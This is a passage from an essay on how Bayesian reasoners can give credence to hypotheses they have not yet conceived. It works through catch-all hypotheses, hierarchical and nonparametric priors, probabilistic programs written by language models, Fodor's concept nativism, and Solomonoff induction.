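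She can avoid this only if her present credence in each old proposition is a weighted average of the credences she might have later. Pettigrew calls this requirement the Weak Reflection Principle. If she thinks her credence in "novel" will end up at either 0.50 or 0.58, her present credence should be between the two, so it can't be 0.6.

The principle permits some strange plans. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. She might plan to lower her credence in "left" to 5/12 if she learns of a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she learns of one within the right. These average out at 1/2, so she satisfies the principle, although she has no reason to make either change. The principle also doesn't limit how she responds to a single new idea after the event, because one can nearly always imagine some other response that would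 have balanced it.

The principle is also hard to apply in detail, since a person can't list the ideas she might have without already having them. But if she expects to add a possibility and take its credence proportionally from the old ones, she knows even without a list that her old credences will all fall. If they add up to 1 now, she breaks the principle. To satisfy it, she has to leave room now for new possibilities, for instance with 0.54 in "novel", 0.36 in "poems" and 0.1 in "something else". When she hears of short stories, she can take their credence from "something else".

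This partly answers the question of whether rationality requires a catch-all. A person who does not expect new ideas can do without one, as Steele and Stefánsson hold. A person who expects to add new possibilities and give them some credence needs a catch-all, and the credence she reserves for it has to match the credence she expects to give them. To choose that amount sensibly, she needs some way to estimate how often new kinds of thing turn up.

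## Hierarchical models and hypotheses nobody listed

To estimate how often new kinds of things turn up, a person needs a view about the process that produces them. In a hierarchical model, higher-level hypotheses describe such a process and determine the probabilities of lower-level ones. Someone using the model doesn't have to list the lower-level hypotheses, because she has a rule for building any of them and working out its prior. Henderson and colleagues think this gives Bayesians a better account of new theories than a catch-all hypothesis does.

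### Learning about one bag from the others

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags full of marbles. On its own, one black marble from a bag is weak evidence about the rest of that bag. But someone who has emptied several other bags and found only one colour in each will expect the rest of this one to be black too. Goodman used the term *overhypothesis* for the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the term for any abstract knowledge that fixes the range of hypotheses at the level below.

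A small example shows how such learning works. Suppose there are two overhypotheses, each with a probability of 0.5. If the bags are uniform, each is all black or all white with equal probability. If they are mixed, each marble is black or white with equal probability, whatever else is in its bag. Someone draws two marbles from each of five bags, and every pair matches. A matching pair is certain if the bags are uniform and has a probability of 1/2 if they are mixed, so the five pairs multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability of uniform bags to 0.97. She then draws a black marble from a sixth bag. The probability that the next one is black too is

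0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985.

Without the first five bags, it would have been 0.75. She may never have thought about the sixth bag before she reached for it, but her overhypotheses already implied a probability for every possible draw from it.

Kemp and colleagues use a continuous version with three levels. The lowest level is the share of black marbles in each bag. The next has two numbers: b, the average share of black across the stack, and c, which is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if each bag resembles the stack as a whole. The third level sets the prior for b and c. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

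(1 + c × b) / (1 + c).

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 this is 0.95, but with b = 0.25 and c = 10 it is only 0.32. Kemp and colleagues simulated observing 20 bags before opening a new one. When half the bags were all black and half all white, updating favoured small values of c, so one black marble from the new bag was enough to predict that nearly all of it was black. When the bags ranged from 10% to 40% black, updating favoured large values of c, and one marble made little difference to the prediction. A model with b and c fixed in advance made the same prediction about the new bag in both cases, because it could not use what was observed in one bag to predict another.

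People seem to make similar inferences. In an experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but estimated that far fewer were obese.

Kemp and colleagues specified the third level and the two colours in advance. Updating could therefore reveal that the bags were uniform, but the model included no hypothesis about a bag of green marbles.

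### Families of curves

Henderson and colleagues apply this structure to scientific theories. On their account a higher-level theory generates lower-level ones, which means that it provides the materials for building them and the constraints they must meet. Conditional probabilities link the levels. If T₂ is a theory at the top, T₁ a theory in the middle and T₀ a specific hypothesis, the prior of T₀ is

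P(T₀) = sum over all T₁ and T₂ of P(T₀ given T₁) × P(T₁ given T₂) × P(T₂).

Evidence bears on a higher-level theory through the lower-level hypotheses it generates. The probability of the data under the theory, called its marginal likelihood, is the average of the data's probabilities under those hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability given the theory.

Their first example is fitting a curve to a set of points. The lowest level contains specific curves, and the middle level contains models such as "straight line", "quadratic" and "cubic". The top level is a choice between two families, polynomials and Fourier series, which are sums of sine waves. Henderson and colleagues sampled noisy points from a cubic curve and gave each family a prior of 0.5. The Fourier family was more probable with only a few points, but the polynomial family overtook it as points accumulated. Either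 family can approximate a curve arbitrarily closely, so fit alone could not have decided between them. But a polynomial needs only four terms to match a cubic exactly, whereas sine waves need many more, and the extra flexibility lowers the marginal likelihood.

Treating higher-level theories as recipes for hypotheses, rather than as sets of hypotheses, also answers an objection from Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober. Every straight line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the curve is at most quadratic". Forster and Sober concluded that a Bayesian can never prefer the linear theory, although scientists often do. Henderson and colleagues reply with an example in which the linear recipe has a probability of 0.6, the quadratic recipe has a probability of 0.4, and a tenth of the curves from the quadratic recipe are lines. The probability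 of a line is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. This is below the probability of a curve that is at most quadratic, which is 1, as logic requires, but the linear recipe is still more probable than the quadratic one.

The curve-fitting test is good evidence that updating can revise something as abstract as the mathematical language in which hypotheses are written. But it doesn't show discovery, because both languages were listed from the start.

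### A disease that nobody had listed

Their second example comes closer. Suppose a doctor is studying how behaviours such as smoking, diseases such as lung cancer and symptoms such as coughing are related. Her higher-level theory, a causal schema, has two parts:

- Every variable is a behaviour, a disease or a symptom, and each class can gain new members.
- Causes run only from behaviours to diseases and from diseases to symptoms.

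The schema comes with rules for building specific networks of causes. One rule gives a lower probability to larger numbers of diseases, and another gives each permitted link a fixed probability. Together, the rules assign a prior probability to every network the schema allows, including networks with diseases the doctor has never considered.

She then finds that factory workers often have chest pain. The schema rules out a direct link from a behaviour to a symptom. She could link factory work to a disease she already knows, and that disease to chest pain, but then factory workers should also have the disease's other symptoms, and they don't. The remaining option is a new disease that factory work causes and that causes chest pain. Suppose the rules made this network initially a hundred times less probable than the one that reuses a known disease. If the patients' records are 10,000 times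 as probable under the new network, conditionalisation makes it a hundred times as probable as the other.

This avoids two difficulties with the catch-all. The doctor did not have to decide, after seeing the data, how much probability to set aside for the new disease, because the schema had already implied a prior for it. She also knew how probable the records would be if the new disease existed, because the schema's assumptions about how diseases behave apply to unlisted diseases too.

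A schema can also speed up learning. Henderson and colleagues cite a simulation by Mansinghka and colleagues with 16 variables, each a disease or a symptom. After 20 examples, the learner put most of the probability on the correct schema, although the data could not yet identify any specific link. After a few more examples, it identified the links almost perfectly. A learner that gave all networks equal priors kept finding links that did not exist, such as links from symptoms to diseases.

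But the doctor has discovered only a node with a cause and a symptom attached. If the disease turns out to be scarring of the lungs by dust, she will need concepts of scarring and dust that the network does not contain.

### Searching without a list

The schema allows infinitely many networks, so nobody can calculate the posterior of each one. Gillies complained that considering every possible hypothesis in advance would be a waste of time. Henderson and colleagues answer that a computer can approximate the posterior without doing so, by a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form it has three steps:

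1. Start with any hypothesis and make a random change to it, such as adding a link or a disease.
2. Multiply prior by likelihood for the old hypothesis and for the new one, and compare the two products.
3. Move to the new hypothesis if its product is larger. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the products. Then repeat.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B, and A's product is twice B's. The computer always accepts a proposed move from B to A, but accepts a proposed move from A to B only half the time. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so it spends twice as long at A as at B. Its shares of time at A and B, 2/3 and 1/3, are their posterior probabilities. The computer never has to add up the products over the whole space, the step in Bayes's theorem that would require a list of every hypothesis.

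In a hierarchical model, a single change at a higher level can give the computer a different set of lower-level hypotheses, as when it switches from polynomials to Fourier series. Mansinghka and colleagues used the method to learn the causal network and the division of variables into classes at the same time. The computer may never consider most of the possible hypotheses, although it could reach any of them if the evidence favored it.

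Henderson and colleagues suggest that this resembles scientific discovery, in which scientists consider a few theories at a time and make changes that can look arbitrary. The comparison is reasonable but limited. The method is guaranteed to find the right posterior only in the long run, and a programmer decided in advance which changes it could make.

### Priors with no fixed number of kinds

The doctor's schema left the number of diseases open. Statisticians have a standard prior for such cases, the Chinese restaurant process. They picture a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer is an item and each table is a kind. When n customers have sat down, the next one joins a table of m people with probability m/(n + α) and starts a new table with probability

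α / (n + α).

The number α is positive, and a larger value means more kinds. Suppose a collector with α = 1 has caught nine beetles: five of one species, three of another and one of a third. The probabilities that the tenth belongs to these species are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for a species she has not seen. By the same rule, if the woman with the wrapped book had received nine books from the same giver, she would assign probability 0.1 to a genre not among them.

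Earman complained that a catch-all hypothesis runs out of probability if each new theory takes half of what is left. In this model, the probability of a new kind also shrinks, but slowly enough that new kinds never stop appearing. With α = 1, the expected number of kinds is 2.9 after 10 items, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000.

In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) traces the rule with α = 1 to Augustus De Morgan, who published it in 1838, and recommends Sandy Zabell's 1992 and 1997 discussions of it. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to discover. To explain how someone can have credences about species she can't conceive of, Schipper leaves out the names and considers only which observations belong to the same kind. Three observations can form five patterns: all the same, all different, or two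 alike in one of three ways. With α = 1, the first pattern has a probability of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. The list of patterns is complete whatever the objects turn out to be, so "the third object is of a new kind" is an ordinary proposition with an ordinary prior.

Conditionalisation then does what Reverse Bayesianism requires. If the tenth beetle belongs to a new species, the probabilities for the next beetle are 5/11, 3/11 and 1/11 for the three old species, 1/11 for the new one and 1/11 for a species not yet seen. The ratio between the first two is still 5 to 3. The collector also has a probability for the new species, which she could not get from Reverse Bayesianism alone. Schipper shows that some other priors that ignore the order of observations do not preserve the ratios.

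One weakness of the simple rule is that it ignores how varied the items have been. A more general version, which Schipper credits to Jim Pitman and Zabell, adds a number d between 0 and 1. If the n items so far belong to k kinds, the probability of a new kind is

(α + d × k) / (n + α).

The table gives this probability for the tenth item when α = 1.

| The first nine items | d = 0 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
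| All of one kind | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Nine different kinds | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Zabell proved that a rule of this form follows if the order of observations doesn't matter, the probability of a new kind depends only on n and k, and the probability of a known kind depends only on n and how often that kind has occurred. Someone using the rule still has to choose α and d, or put a prior on them.

Statisticians apply such a rule to data by combining it with a prior for what a new kind would be like. Suppose nine coins from a box are known to be fair. With α = 1, the tenth coin has a 0.1 chance of being a new kind before it is tossed, and it then lands heads ten times in a row. If a new kind's chance of heads has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the probability of ten heads is 1/11 for a new kind and 1/1024 for a fair coin. The probability that the coin is a new kind therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.91. Kemp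 and colleagues describe a model that can similarly add kinds of category, such as objects, which tend to share a shape, and substances, which tend to share a material.

In each case the new kind, such as another species of beetle or another bias for a coin, belongs to a type the person already has.

### In what sense the hypothesis was there already

Henderson and colleagues write that their approach is valid only where the hierarchy is fixed and known, and can reasonably be expected not to change during the investigation. They use Earman's distinction between weak and strong scientific revolutions. In a weak revolution, scientists adopt a theory that was already in their space of possibilities, although nobody had articulated it. In a strong revolution, they adopt a completely new possibility. Hierarchical models cover only the weak kind. Henderson and colleagues reply that weak revolutions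 happen all the time, and that supposed strong ones usually owe a good deal to earlier frameworks.

One of their own examples shows what makes a revolution weak. Biologists once held that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins and never the other way. They then discovered an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and replaced the rule with one that allows this. Anyone who had the old schema could have drawn the extra arrow from RNA to DNA, so the revolution was weak. Forming the concept of DNA took more than redrawing arrows. An earlier framework may well have guided the scientists who formed it, but the revolution would be weak only if that framework had also given the new theory a probability.

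One could add another level, at which the classes and the permitted arrows are themselves hypotheses. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the highest is simple or general enough to be innate. But someone still has to specify the hypotheses at each new level.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that no learner can add to the set of hypotheses it is able to represent. She calls this set the latent hypothesis space and distinguishes it from the explicit space, which contains the hypotheses the learner is considering. Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with endless paper. Its latent space includes *The Tempest*, even if nobody has typed it, but not a poem in Russian or a painting by Vermeer. Learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then tests them. It never adds to the latent space, because any process that did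 so would follow rules, and those rules would define a larger latent space that already existed. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear at random, with no explanation. Perfors therefore accepts Jerry Fodor's claim that all concepts are innate but considers it trivial, because the brain must be able to represent whatever it comes to represent.

This is a convincing argument about capacity, but conditionalisation can raise the probability of a latent hypothesis only if something has already determined its prior and what it predicts. The doctor's new disease meets this condition because her schema determined both. General relativity probably did not meet it for a nineteenth-century physicist, although the physicist's brain could presumably have represented the theory.

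A computer program does contain the schema and its probabilities, but even for the doctor the rule may be an idealisation. Kemp and colleagues present their models as theories of what a learner can infer from the data, not as descriptions of the steps people go through.

Model averaging can be tested in the same way. Suppose a statistician has 15 variables and averages over every linear regression that uses some selection of them. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, such models, and she will never look at most of them. If only the third, seventh and twelfth variables matter, averaging can put nearly all the weight on the model that uses those three, even though she never thought of it. That model was latent in her list, and the rule that generated the list gave it a prior. A model that used a sixteenth variable she never measured was not latent. The ten oil-price models that Draper averaged had been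 written one by one, so no unwritten model had any weight. Averaging can therefore reach unconsidered hypotheses only if a rule generates the list, and it can do so to the same extent as a hierarchical model with the same rule.

In neuroscience, *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* sets aside the question of how models are created. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, also from neuroscience, describes a learner that has seen only birds and then meets a cat. The learner's model has spare hidden states, which are categories with no content yet, and one of them comes to represent cats. The learner gains a category it could not have described beforehand, but the designer had already included an empty place for it.

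### Models that a language model writes on demand

In several recent systems, a large language model generates the hypotheses, replacing a schema that a scientist would write by hand. It usually writes each hypothesis as a probabilistic program, a piece of code that defines a probability distribution. These systems can introduce variables that their designers never thought of. Whether they use a fixed prior depends on how they weight the programs.

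In one case the answer is yes. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a user describe a problem in ordinary words. The language model writes many programs for it, and each program's weight is proportional to

P(program given the description) × P(data given the program).

The first factor is the probability that the language model would write that program. Nobody needs to calculate it, because the model writes probable programs more often. Domke points out that this is Bayesian model averaging with a language model as the prior. In one test, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted a forecast for the next day. Of 1,024 programs, 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and put the probability of rain at about 0.36. One program that allowed for dependence over several days received most of the weight, and the final forecast was 0.79.

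Here the latent space is every program the language model might write, and each has a prior before the data arrive. But the prior depends on the user's description. If she remembers something and rewrites the description, she gets a new prior, which may not equal the old one conditionalised on what she remembered. The prior can also depend on how hypotheses happen to be written. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) notes the possible objection that a hypothesis gains weight if the language model tends to write it in many different ways, which is a new form of Tukey's worry about padded lists.

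A wide range of programs may not include the true model. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, see no reason to expect that it will. They generated 250 programs to predict American counties' losses from hurricanes, 250 for floods and 250 for wildfires. In all three cases, averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program. Stacking put between 59% and 76% on its top program, and predicted losses in new counties about as well as averaging did.

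Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, also treat the language model's distribution over programs as a prior, but let it revise promising programs in several rounds. They prove that an idealised version converges on the correct posterior if, among other conditions, the language model can propose every program with positive posterior probability. In the practical version, the language model is given the results of earlier programs, so its proposals no longer come from the prior. When Wahl and colleagues removed a hormone mechanism from a published model of the kidney, the system found replacements close to the original. They acknowledge that discovery depends on what the language model can propose.

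In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) give up a fixed prior. Updating cannot introduce a missing type of equation, so they use a language model to propose new equations based on where the current ones fit badly. A separate program fits these to all the data, keeps the best and gives every equation in the pool an equal prior. A new equation's prior therefore rises from zero to an equal share, while the ratios between the priors of the equations that stay don't change, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. But the data that prompted a new equation also count in its favour, so the method risks the same double counting as the person who thought of a changing coin only after seeing the tosses. Even so, it had the lowest final prediction error on all four sets of simulated experiments that Yuh and colleagues tried.

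Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) also describe a system without a fixed prior in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. Their theory is that people think by building a small mental model for each situation and reasoning within it. In their system, a language model reads a story about a sporting event, recalls relevant background knowledge and writes a program, which then answers questions by ordinary Bayesian inference. At most stages, the language model scores several drafts on how useful they look and keeps the best. At the last stage, the system takes the first program that runs. It does not weight programs by how well they predict the data.

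In their third experiment, Wong and colleagues added comments from members of the public, who had been asked for details that would change their predictions. One person wrote that an athlete called Ness had just had an energy drink. The system wrote a program in which an energy drink multiplies pulling strength by 1.3. No earlier model of the sport had included a variable for energy drinks. The system's answers matched those of 20 human participants substantially better than the language model's own answers did.

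This supports the idea that people reason coherently within a model they have just built, but it doesn't show that one prior governs how they move from one model to the next. Each story was separate, so nobody had to revise an old model, and the theory has no rule linking a person's credences before she hears about the drink to her credences afterwards. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) studies people who receive evidence step by step, and finds that their behavior is best explained by sequential probabilistic reasoning over hypotheses expressed in a mixture of language and code.

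Wong and colleagues also found that their system was better at recombining elements of its example programs than at inventing new ones. It could not interpret a remark that an athlete was fast until he rolled his ankle in the fourth match. After the researchers added an example program that represented temporal order, the system could represent events before, during and after a match. It used Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. Newer models are far more capable, so the failure is weak evidence about what such systems can invent today.

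## Whether one universal language can hold every concept

Systems that write programs on demand can introduce new variables because a programming language can express far more than its designers had in mind. A learner who started with such a language and a prior over everything she could say in it would never have to add a hypothesis. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human learners must already have a language that can express every concept they will ever learn. Computer scientists have separately worked out a prior for an ideal learner of this kind.

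### Fodor's argument

Fodor held that people think in an inner language. Its simplest terms are primitive concepts, which have no definition in terms of other concepts. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
2. To test a hypothesis, the learner must be able to state it in concepts she already has.
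3. If the new concept is a combination of old ones, her language could already express it.
4. If it is not a combination of old ones, she cannot state the hypothesis, so she cannot test it.

Learning therefore never increases the expressive power of her language, which is the range of things she could say in it. Suppose she learns in an experiment that a "dax" is anything small or red. She already had "small", "red" and "or", so she learned only which combination the word stands for. Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning. Rule and Piantadosi note that the same is true of Bayesian learners, because updating needs a fixed set of hypotheses.

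A few primitives might still be enough to build every other concept. In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all attempts to define everyday concepts had failed, so most of these concepts, notoriously including "carburetor", must be primitive and therefore unlearned. In his view, experience might trigger such a concept but would not supply evidence for it. He ended the 1981 paper by admitting that he was not convinced. But in 2008 he argued that nobody can learn even "green or triangular", because testing the relevant hypothesis already requires using the concept.

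### How a child might learn "seven"

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the premises that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts must be combinations of old ones. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) starts with an easy case. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form a concept of "the same kind of animal as that" without comparing any hypotheses. That person could not have defined the concept in their old terms, but they already expected animals to come in kinds, so they had a place for it, much as the beetle collector's model has a place for a new species.

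Exact numbers are harder, because Carey thinks children have no such place for them. Infants can keep track of up to three individual objects and can estimate the rough size of larger sets, but neither ability distinguishes ten things from eleven. Carey describes how children get from there to "seven":

1. At about two, a child memorises the list "one, two, three, four" and so on, and recites it while pointing at things. The words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
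2. Over the next year and a half or more, she learns what "one" means, then "two", "three" and sometimes "four", by matching each word to a remembered set of that size.
3. She notices that when she counts three things, she finishes on the word "three".
4. She lines up the two orders, so that the next word on the list goes with one more thing in the set. She concludes that this holds for all the words she can recite, including "seven".

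Carey calls this Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The child first learns the word as a placeholder, and the word then gets its meaning from its position in a structure the child has just built.

In *Innate and Learned* (2014), Georges Rey objects that a child can use an analogy only if she can understand it, so Carey's bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is meant to explain. He distinguishes possessing a concept (having the potential to use it) from manifesting it (being able to use it now), and argues that Carey's evidence concerns only which concepts children manifest.

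Carey answers that this sense of possession is empty, because everyone would possess at birth every concept they ever came to use. She compares the child to the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars and finds north by watching which point the night sky turns around. Nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turns around a different point learn that point instead. They could learn any of a vast number of star patterns, but they don't have all those patterns in mind and choose among them.

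Carey seems right that this kind of potential is not a hypothesis with a credence. Rey's point, like Perfors's point about latent spaces, still holds as a claim about capacity.

Carey's evidence that bootstrapping involves no hypothesis testing is weaker. Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, a grey parrot, to use the words for one to six. She then taught him that the numeral 7 is bigger than 6 and that 8 is bigger than 7, without showing him either numeral with a set of things. The first time someone asked him how many things were in a set of seven, he gave the right word. When asked to pick out sets of seven or eight, he was right 11 times out of 12. Carey points out that Alex had received no feedback on these answers. But his earlier numbers had gone up in steps of one, and a hierarchical Bayesian model that had learned this would also predict that 7 means one more than six.

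### Concepts built from simpler parts

Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a program can learn to count by the route Carey rejects. Their model has 15 primitives, including concepts of sets with exactly one, two, three and four members, and the operation "next word on the list". It receives sets of one to ten things paired with number words, and uses Bayesian inference to compare more than 11,000 hypotheses built from the primitives. It arrives at a general rule: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise remove a member, find the word for what is left, and say the next word.

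The model goes through the same stages in the same order as children. Carey objects that the modellers chose the 15 relevant primitives for it, whereas a child has many other concepts and would have to work out which ones matter. The model is good evidence that a fixed language can be enough for learning to count, but weaker evidence that children learn this way.

Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, starts with far less. His learner has two rules for rearranging symbols:

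K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K keeps the first of two things and drops the second. S applies x to z, and applies the result to whatever y gives for z. Neither rule mentions truth or number, but combinations of the two can express any computation. For example, let "true" be K and "false" be S K. Then

true x y = K x y → x

false x y = S K x y → K y (x y) → y.

So "p x y" means "if p, then x; otherwise y". A learner with only these two rules could build this piece of logic without starting with any logical concepts. Piantadosi's program searches for combinations that reproduce a given set of facts, and it has found structures for logic, number, family relationships and several other subjects.

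This weakens Fodor's case that everyday concepts are primitive. Even if nobody can define "carburetor" in other everyday words, the concept might still consist of simpler operations that are not themselves concepts. Rule and Piantadosi go further and argue that the human mind is Turing-universal, able to express every possible computation. If concepts are computations, the mind can already express all of them. Rule and Piantadosi therefore accept Fodor's conclusion that learning cannot increase expressive power, but deny that this makes learning concepts impossible.

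The assumption that concepts are computations is open to dispute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. People there could perform the same computations as we do when thinking about "water", but they would be thinking about a different liquid. Piantadosi suspects that we learn more from this example about the word "meaning" than about minds. His answer may be enough for a theory of prediction, but it does not explain how a combination of S and K comes to be about one liquid and not another.

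Real learners also have limited memories. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot consider a hypothesis that needs six primitives. If it names two combinations of three primitives each, it can express that hypothesis with two symbols. Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that a learner who generates hypotheses at random, like the computer that searched for a doctor's unlisted disease, may hit on one by luck without having had the ability to think of it. She can therefore test the hypothesis without already possessing the concept.

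Fodor and Rey call a concept new only if no combination of the learner's primitives could express it, while Carey calls it new if the learner could not previously use it in thought. "Seven" could be new to a child in Carey's sense but not in Fodor and Rey's. Carey's sense matters more for deciding whether a person learned by updating, because a hypothesis the person could express but not yet use in thought still needs a prior. Updating can cover every such hypothesis only if some rule assigns priors to everything the language can express.

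### A prior over every program

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964. He represented the observations as a string of 0s and 1s and the hypotheses as computer programs that print strings. A program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin ten times. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines it, the weight of a string s is

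M(s) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with s.

A program is "minimal" if it ends with the last bit the computer needs to read before it has printed s. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again with every possible ending. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of s followed by a 1, divided by the combined weight of s followed by either bit.

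Suppose only two programs matter, a 10-bit one that prints 010101 and so on forever, and a 14-bit one that prints 01010 and then only 0s. After 01010, both fit, and the shorter one has 16 times the weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94. A 1 would rule out the longer program.

This is ordinary conditionalisation with an enormous hypothesis space. Any theory that a computer could use to predict the data already has a prior, even if nobody has thought of it. For example, a program that predicts Mercury's orbit from general relativity already had a prior in 1850.

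Solomonoff also proved that the mixture learns. Let μ be the true source of the bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over an unlimited number of steps, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ),

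apart from a constant that does not depend on the source. The proof has three steps:

1. The mixture includes the program for μ, so it gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. The logarithm of μ's probability divided by the mixture's is therefore never more than K(μ) × ln 2. For a whole string, this logarithm is the sum of the corresponding logarithms for each bit, and the expected value of each is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions at that step.
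3. With two possible outcomes, the squared error is at most half the divergence. Adding up all the steps gives the bound.

(Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a bound twice as large because they add the squared errors for 0 and for 1 at each step.)

If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most about 347. On average, it therefore misses the true probability by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 predictions, even if the sequence never ends.

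Program lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose that someone switches to a different language, and that a 100-bit translator lets the new computer run any program written in the old one. K(μ) then rises by at most 100, so the bound rises by at most

100 × 0.3466 = 34.66,

or about 35, whatever the source and however long the sequence.

If a change of language makes a hypothesis 100 bits longer or shorter, it divides or multiplies the hypothesis's weight by about 10³⁰. It could also mean another 100 predictions that are no better than guesses. That matters little over millions of observations, but with few observations, the choice of language can matter more than the data. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for any particular sequence, one can choose two languages so that the ratio between the probabilities they assign it is as large as one likes. A language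 could even have general relativity as a one-bit command, so choosing a language is also a way of choosing a prior.

The bound also assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Sterkenburg finds it hard to say whether nature meets this condition, but he also gives a guarantee that holds for every sequence. A predictor's loss on each observation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that observation. If a computable predictor has weight 2^(−200) in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 200 bits. So if a fairly short program predicts the weather well, the mixture will eventually do about as well on average, even if the weather's source is not computable.

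### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more serious limitation of Solomonoff's mixture is that no computer can calculate it. Putnam had shown in 1963 that something like this was unavoidable, by proving that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. He was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction.

Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. Take any computable method for predicting bits, and build a sequence against it:

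1. Calculate the probability that the method gives to each possible next bit.
2. Write down the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or either one if they are equal.
3. Add that bit to the sequence and repeat.

The method never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. But the pattern is computable, because a program that runs these three steps prints exactly this sequence.

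The person who started with a uniform prior on the coin's chance of heads is easy to defeat in this way. Before the first toss, she gives heads and tails one half each, so the sequence can begin with tails. Her probability of heads falls to 1/3, so the next result is heads. That returns her to one half, and another tails lowers her probability of heads to 2/5, so heads comes next. If every tie goes to tails, the sequence alternates forever and she never notices the pattern.

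She could add strict alternation to her hypotheses, but the same three steps would then produce a different sequence that defeats her new method. The argument applies however many hypotheses she adds, as long as her predictions are computable.

Averaging over all computable probability distributions meets Putnam's first condition but fails his second. No computer can list exactly these distributions, because it cannot determine in general which programs will keep producing output. Solomonoff, and later the mathematician Leonid Levin, tried to avoid this problem by including programs that may stop printing. A computer can list all the programs in this larger set. It can also approximate M(s) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with s.

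Sterkenburg explains that this is still not enough, because a prediction divides one such weight by another, and a better estimate of the denominator can lower the estimated prediction. He proves that no calculation could approximate the prediction from below. If one could, a computer could print 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, then print a 0, and start again. The mixture would then be wrong at each of infinitely many 0s in a computable sequence, which contradicts the fact that it is certain to learn every such sequence.

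A computer can therefore produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can never determine how close they are. With any computable stopping rule, Putnam's original argument applies again. More powerful, hypothetical computers do not help, because Sterkenburg shows that the same two proofs apply at every higher level of the standard hierarchy. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) adds further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

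Defenders reply that the mixture is an ideal for real methods to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language, so the ideal offers little guidance. The philosopher Sven Neth adds that two computable approximations need not eventually agree. If defenders rely on approximation to answer the complaint about computability, they therefore cannot also rely on eventual agreement to answer the complaint about the choice of language.

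The universal prior gives a credence to theories nobody has thought of, but nobody could have calculated that credence, so it cannot be the one a physicist in 1850 used.

### A world that contains other learners

An opponent in a game could also produce the sequence that defeats a predictor, by working out what the predictor expects and doing something else. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under one condition, the strategies of players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating approach an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The condition is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", which roughly means that it gives some positive weight to what the other players actually do.

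When two agents reason about each other, it is difficult to ensure that each considers the strategy the other actually uses. Suppose that Ann and Bob each list all computable strategies the other might use, average over them, and choose the best response. No computer can calculate that response, so neither agent's actual strategy is on the other's list. Shortening the lists may not help, because the best response to a shorter list can also lie outside it.

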